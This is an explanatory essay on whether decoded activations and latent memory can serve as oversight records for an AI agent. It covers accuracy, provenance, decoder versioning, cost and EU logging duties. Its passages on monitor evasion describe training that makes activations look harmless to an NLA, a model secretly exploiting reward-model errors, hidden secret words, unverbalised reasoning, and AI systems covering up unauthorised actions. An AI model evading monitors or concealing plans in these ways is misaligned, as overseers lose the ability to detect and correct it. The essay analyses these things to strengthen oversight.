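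An oversight record has to be accurate on individual details, not just on average, because people consult it about one amount or one date. NextMem's decoder is nearly perfect on short sentences, but in one longer passage it changed a city and a pet without marking either change as uncertain. The source text supported only about a quarter of the specific details in one NLA's descriptions. The best soft prompt translator named most of the right labels but added wrong ones. In one set of tests, about half of the oracle answers were too general to use.

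The reader of a record also has a harder task than most experiments test. Denamganaï's reconstructor did little better than chance at telling a true account from a false one, even though it was given both to compare. Someone reading a record sees only one account and has to decide whether it is true. To automate that decision, the firm would need a cut-off score that works for every conversation, and Denamganaï acknowledges that the experiments don't provide one.

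A score that always ranks the true account of a conversation above a false one may still fail to separate true entries from false ones in a file. Suppose the true account of one conversation scores 0.95 and the false one 0.94, while in another conversation the scores are 0.90 and 0.89. The true account scores higher both times, but any cut-off low enough to accept the true account at 0.90 also accepts the false one at 0.94.

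The firm could instead leave out entries with low confidence. Bauer and colleagues' filter for agreement between samples made the remaining oracle answers much more accurate, but it left more than 80% of cases without an answer. Such a filter would be a reasonable way to choose leads, but it would leave most of an oversight record blank.

### Source and time

An entry about stored memory needs at least two dates, one for when the information was stored and one for when it was used. Zhang and colleagues note that an agent may not use stored information until much later. If the agent phones the client on 4 May, the firm needs to know whether the request was in memory by then and whether the agent loaded it before calling. The decoded text shows neither, so the system has to log each write and each use as it happens. With this log, the firm can trace decoded text to a particular set of vectors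 and usually to a particular passage, though not in Memorilla, which draws on all its stored documents at once.

A soft prompt has no source passage, so its description can be traced only to a dataset and a training run, and only if the developer kept them. For an oracle or an NLA, the system can save the activation with its layer, position and the version of the target model. An oracle's record also needs the exact question.

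Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led the verbalizer to write a particular statement. For example, if a description says that the client asked for no calls, an auditor can trace the phrase to the activation at "audit" but can't find what in that activation produced it. A linear probe is easier to trace because its score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, so an auditor can see how much each number contributed.

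### Repeating the reading

Two readouts of the same vectors may differ because decoders usually choose each word at random according to its probability. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sample their descriptions at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. NextMem's decoder also samples.

If a memory decoder gives "4,200" a probability of 0.7 and "2,400" a probability of 0.3, two separate readings will differ on the refund amount 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). The firm could make the decoder always pick the most probable word, which would produce "4,200" nearly every time. But this would hide the uncertainty without making the answer more accurate. A better record would include, say, twenty sampled readings and the number of times each amount appeared.

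Removing the randomness doesn't guarantee identical results either. One of the patching experiments showed that scheduling the same computations differently can change a decoder's answers. The operator should therefore save the text, along with the settings, when the decoder first produces it. A saved readout proves what the decoder wrote at the time, but the text may still be wrong.

The archived vectors also have to be the ones the agent used. NextMem has a compact version that rounds each number to one of sixteen values and stores a scale for each dimension for approximating the originals. If the agent uses the full vectors but the archive holds the compact ones, an auditor will decode slightly different vectors from those the agent used. NextMem tolerates small errors well, so this would rarely matter for a short note, but the firm can avoid the mismatch by archiving whichever version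 the agent loads.

### When the decoder or the model changes

A later version of a decoder may read the same vectors differently, and not necessarily better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed an NLA through its training on the model that secretly exploited errors in reward models. Mentions of this motive in the descriptions generally increased, but they spiked about halfway through for reasons the researchers don't understand. They suggest that an NLA's ability to report a particular concept may not improve steadily. An auditor using a copy from the middle of training might have found the motive in the description of an activation, while a later copy's description of the same activation didn't mention it.

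Oracles can also get worse with more training, so an operator can't assume that one trained on more data is a better tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles first to recover nearby words and then to answer questions. On one test, the oracles trained on two or three million examples of the first task ignored the question and tried to reproduce the preceding text.

Every entry should therefore record the decoder's version. Before an upgrade, the firm could run the old and new versions on the same few hundred saved vectors and compare the results. If the results showed different amounts, the firm would need the source text to find out which was right.

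A decoder may also fail when the target model changes, because it learned to read activations from one version and the next may represent things differently. Limited evidence suggests that decoders can still work after small changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report good transfer between fine-tuned versions of a model, but say they didn't study it carefully. They usually train their NLAs from early snapshots of a Claude model, and these NLAs also seem to work on the original pretrained model and on other versions derived from it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* also found little loss of FVE on lightly retrained models. But FVE is a poor guide to whether the details in an NLA's output are true, so these results don't show that an old NLA can accurately report what the new training added.

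There is direct evidence that an older oracle can work on a changed model. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle on the original Gemma, and it could still name some of the secret words that later versions had been trained to hide. Bersia and Gaintseva found that an oracle trained on the suspect model did worse than one trained on the original. Updating the oracle each time the model changes could therefore make it miss what changed. Soft prompt translators probably work with only one base model, so changing the base model would require a new translator.

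Stored memory is more exposed to this problem, since the vectors can outlast the model that wrote them. Gou describes precomputed memory as tied to the model version. In NextMem, the encoder learns to write vectors for one particular frozen decoder. If the firm moves to a new base model and trains a new encoder-decoder pair, the new encoder might turn the refund note into completely different vectors, and there is no reason to expect the new decoder to decode the old ones correctly.

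The firm would then have to keep the old base model and the old decoder for as long as it might need the records. NextMem's encoder and decoder are small sets of extra weights on a shared model, so they are easy to store, but someone also has to keep software that can run them. Alternatively, the firm could decode every memory before the switch and save the text, which would include any decoding errors. If it has kept the source text, it can encode everything again.

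### Independence from the system described

Most decoders start as copies of the target model or a closely related model, so the decoder and target can share a limitation, such as being unable to describe a hidden rule.

Even so, an NLA's readout is probably more independent than the agent's own explanation. If asked why it didn't phone, the agent can draw on the whole conversation to come up with a plausible reason. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a verbalizer is less able to do this because it receives only one activation. They also suggest that it may report honestly even when the target model wouldn't, because training rewards it for describing the activation fully.

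An oracle has the same advantages, but whoever writes the question can influence the answer. The soft prompt translator learned from official task descriptions, so it tends to describe a soft prompt as its developer would. This is a serious weakness if the record is meant to check the developer.

One advantage of decoded memory text is that the firm can test the decoder on notes whose text it still has. But a client's usual refunds can influence what the decoder writes. The bank's record of the payment would therefore be a better check than the client's history, because neither the agent nor the decoder had any part in producing that record.

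### Rewarding harmless-looking readouts

Suppose the company that supplies the agent penalises it during training whenever an NLA description mentions ignoring a client's request. Training can reduce the penalty either by stopping the agent from planning to ignore requests or by changing its activations so that the NLA describes the same plan as something harmless, such as "clarifying the request". Both changes earn the same reward, so training will favour whichever is easier to make. The second change can happen even if nobody intends to deceive and the agent doesn't know that the NLA exists.

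This training makes a harmless readout weaker evidence. Suppose a supervisor thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent plans to ignore a request. Before the training, the readout looks harmless in 95% of cases where the agent has no such plan and in 40% of cases where it does. A harmless readout then lowers the supervisor's estimate from 10% to about 4.5%. If training raises those figures to 99% and 97%, the same readout lowers the estimate only to 9.8%. The file would contain more harmless readouts but almost no information about the agent's plans.

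Rewarding the *decoder* for harmless text would cause a similar problem, because the easiest way to earn the reward is to write vague statements that are true of nearly everything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also think that NLA training, if continued long enough, would likely lead to text that people can't interpret, although they haven't seen this happen. A reward unrelated to what the activation encodes could make this more likely.

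Selection can have the same effect without any training on the readouts. If the supplier trains ten agents and releases the one whose descriptions show the fewest problems, it may pick the agent whose bad plans the NLA is worst at detecting. The supplier should therefore keep the decoder that produces its records out of both training and selection. Dingeto's RECAP also trains the target model to suit a decoder, but it rewards the model for keeping chosen facts readable, whether or not they look bad.

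### Running cost

An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript at one layer would produce about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, which are common in real audits. They also consider it infeasible to describe every token a model produces during a full reinforcement learning run, although probes or sparse autoencoders might need little enough compute to run at that scale.

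Auditors therefore have to choose which parts of a transcript to describe. This is fine for finding leads, because an auditor usually has some idea where the trouble is. But a record of only the parts that looked suspicious at the time would omit parts that became important later.

With windows of 64 positions and descriptions of at most 150 tokens, Bazzani and Mossing's averaging method would cut the total to less than 24,000 tokens, but it tends to lose details that appear at only one position. Repeated sampling increases the total, by a factor of twenty if each activation is described twenty times.

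Someone also has to read the output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that language models can search, group and summarise descriptions across many activations. This would make five million tokens manageable, but the firm's record would contain the summarising model's mistakes as well as the NLA's.

The other readouts take much less compute. Decoding a thirty-token note twenty times produces about 600 tokens. An oracle's answers are usually short, so the compute depends mainly on the number of questions and activations. A soft prompt needs only one description, although training the translator took about three days.

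### What nobody has shown about memory tokens

Pan, Karvonen, Bauer, Fraser-Taliente and their colleagues all tested their decoders on activations from a running model. None of their papers reports a test of an activation oracle or an NLA on stored memory tokens. The table's judgements on oracles and NLAs therefore apply only to activations, and the tools may perform better or worse on an agent's memory.

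Most of these tools may well work poorly on memory tokens like NextMem's, because they were not trained on the layer or the encoder that the tokens come from. A decoder trained on memory tokens from the start might avoid this problem.

The accounting firm could test an NLA on its own notes. It could encode a thousand of them, train the NLA on most of the resulting vectors, and check the NLA's descriptions of the rest for amounts, dates and words such as "not". This would be easier to grade than most tests on activations, because the firm would know what each note contained. The firm would still need a separate test of what the agent can do with the vectors.

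### Keeping the text beside the vectors

It would be simpler for the firm to keep the original note as a record of what it said, since the text already exists when the system compresses it. The text needs about a thirtieth of the space that even NextMem's compact vectors take up, so keeping both adds roughly 3% to the storage.

Keeping the original text needn't slow the agent down. Gou distinguishes information used in the model's current computation from information in storage, which takes far fewer resources to hold. The agent can work from the vectors while the text stays on a disk where only auditors read it. ElasticMem already keeps each passage beside its vectors.

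The larger problems with storing the text are privacy and deletion. Some designers value latent memory because people can't easily read it, and a stored copy of the text removes that protection. The firm could encrypt the text and limit who can open it, but it would have to manage the keys. If a client asks the firm to delete a note, it has to delete the text, the vectors and any readouts. Gou's list of the difficulties in making a system forget includes tracking such derived copies and proving that they are gone. If the firm deleted only the text, the agent could still use the memory, but the auditor could no longer check it.

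Some memories have no single source text, because the system computed them from a long series of actions or by merging older memories. The firm could then have either a decoder or the agent write a text when the memory is stored. A decoder's text, written from the new vectors, at least describes what the system stored, subject to the decoder's errors. The agent's summary of what it has just done may be more fluent, but nothing ensures that the vectors contain the same information. Either text is easier to check at that point than years later, because the logs and the people involved are still available.

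If the firm keeps the original text, it can see what went into the memory, but the agent may still act on an amount that the compression step garbled. The firm can also save a cryptographic hash of the vectors, a short code that changes if any of the numbers change. A matching hash shows that these are the same vectors the system stored with the text, but not that they encode it.

To check that, the system could decode the vectors immediately and compare the result with the note. It should also ask the agent a few questions to answer from the vectors alone, such as how large the refund was and whether it may phone. The agent needs its own test because NextMem's decoder recovered far more from the vectors than a model did when answering from them directly. If the agent fails, the firm can give it the text instead. These checks take extra computation for every stored note, so the firm might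 limit them to payments and clients' instructions.

A readout has a narrower purpose once the text is on file. Denamganaï argues that giving a monitor the activations as well as the transcript can improve its performance only on questions that the transcript doesn't settle. A reader with the note doesn't need a decoder to find out what the client asked for. A decoder could still help show what the vectors now encode or what the agent plans to do, but claims about plans are the hardest to verify.

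### Current use in monitoring

Anthropic already uses activation readouts to look for problems in new models, as in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also planned to use NLAs in future audits to check whether models suspect they are being tested without saying so. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) lists monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words as a current focus of Anthropic's interpretability team. Lindsey calls it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly.

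Monitoring of this kind only has to flag possible problems for further investigation. If a monitor raises a false alarm, someone can check the transcript and dismiss it, and if it misses a problem, another safeguard may catch it. If people rely only on a record, they have neither of these ways to catch its errors.

Lindsey's reasons for this work also show why developers may come to depend more on readouts. The main alternative, reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, may be getting less informative. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, readouts will become more valuable compared with the alternatives even if they don't become more accurate.

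Investigations after an incident come closer to needing a record. Lindsey mentions cases in which AI systems attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and Lindsey wants them to produce explanations the public can follow. A public explanation that quotes a readout should also include the evidence for it, such as the tool calls or the result of rerunning the model with a changed prompt.

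### Legal logging duties

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, will require high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. To make a system's operation traceable to a degree that suits its purpose, the logs must include events that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same new date. For high-risk AI built into other products, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

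An agent that only records and pays refunds probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but one that assessed clients' credit might. If the rules did apply, readouts would be a poor substitute for the log. The system can log events as they happen, such as loading the client's memory at 09:14 and sending a payment of 4,200 dollars at 09:15. A readout such as "The agent intended to follow the client's instructions" is a decoder's interpretation of a vector, possibly produced months later.

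The log could still point to the memory tokens the agent loaded and to a readout of them. Article 12 doesn't mention latent memory, so it is unclear whether a log that points only to unreadable vectors would make the system traceable enough. A firm that had kept the text beside the vectors could much more easily show an inspector what information the agent received.
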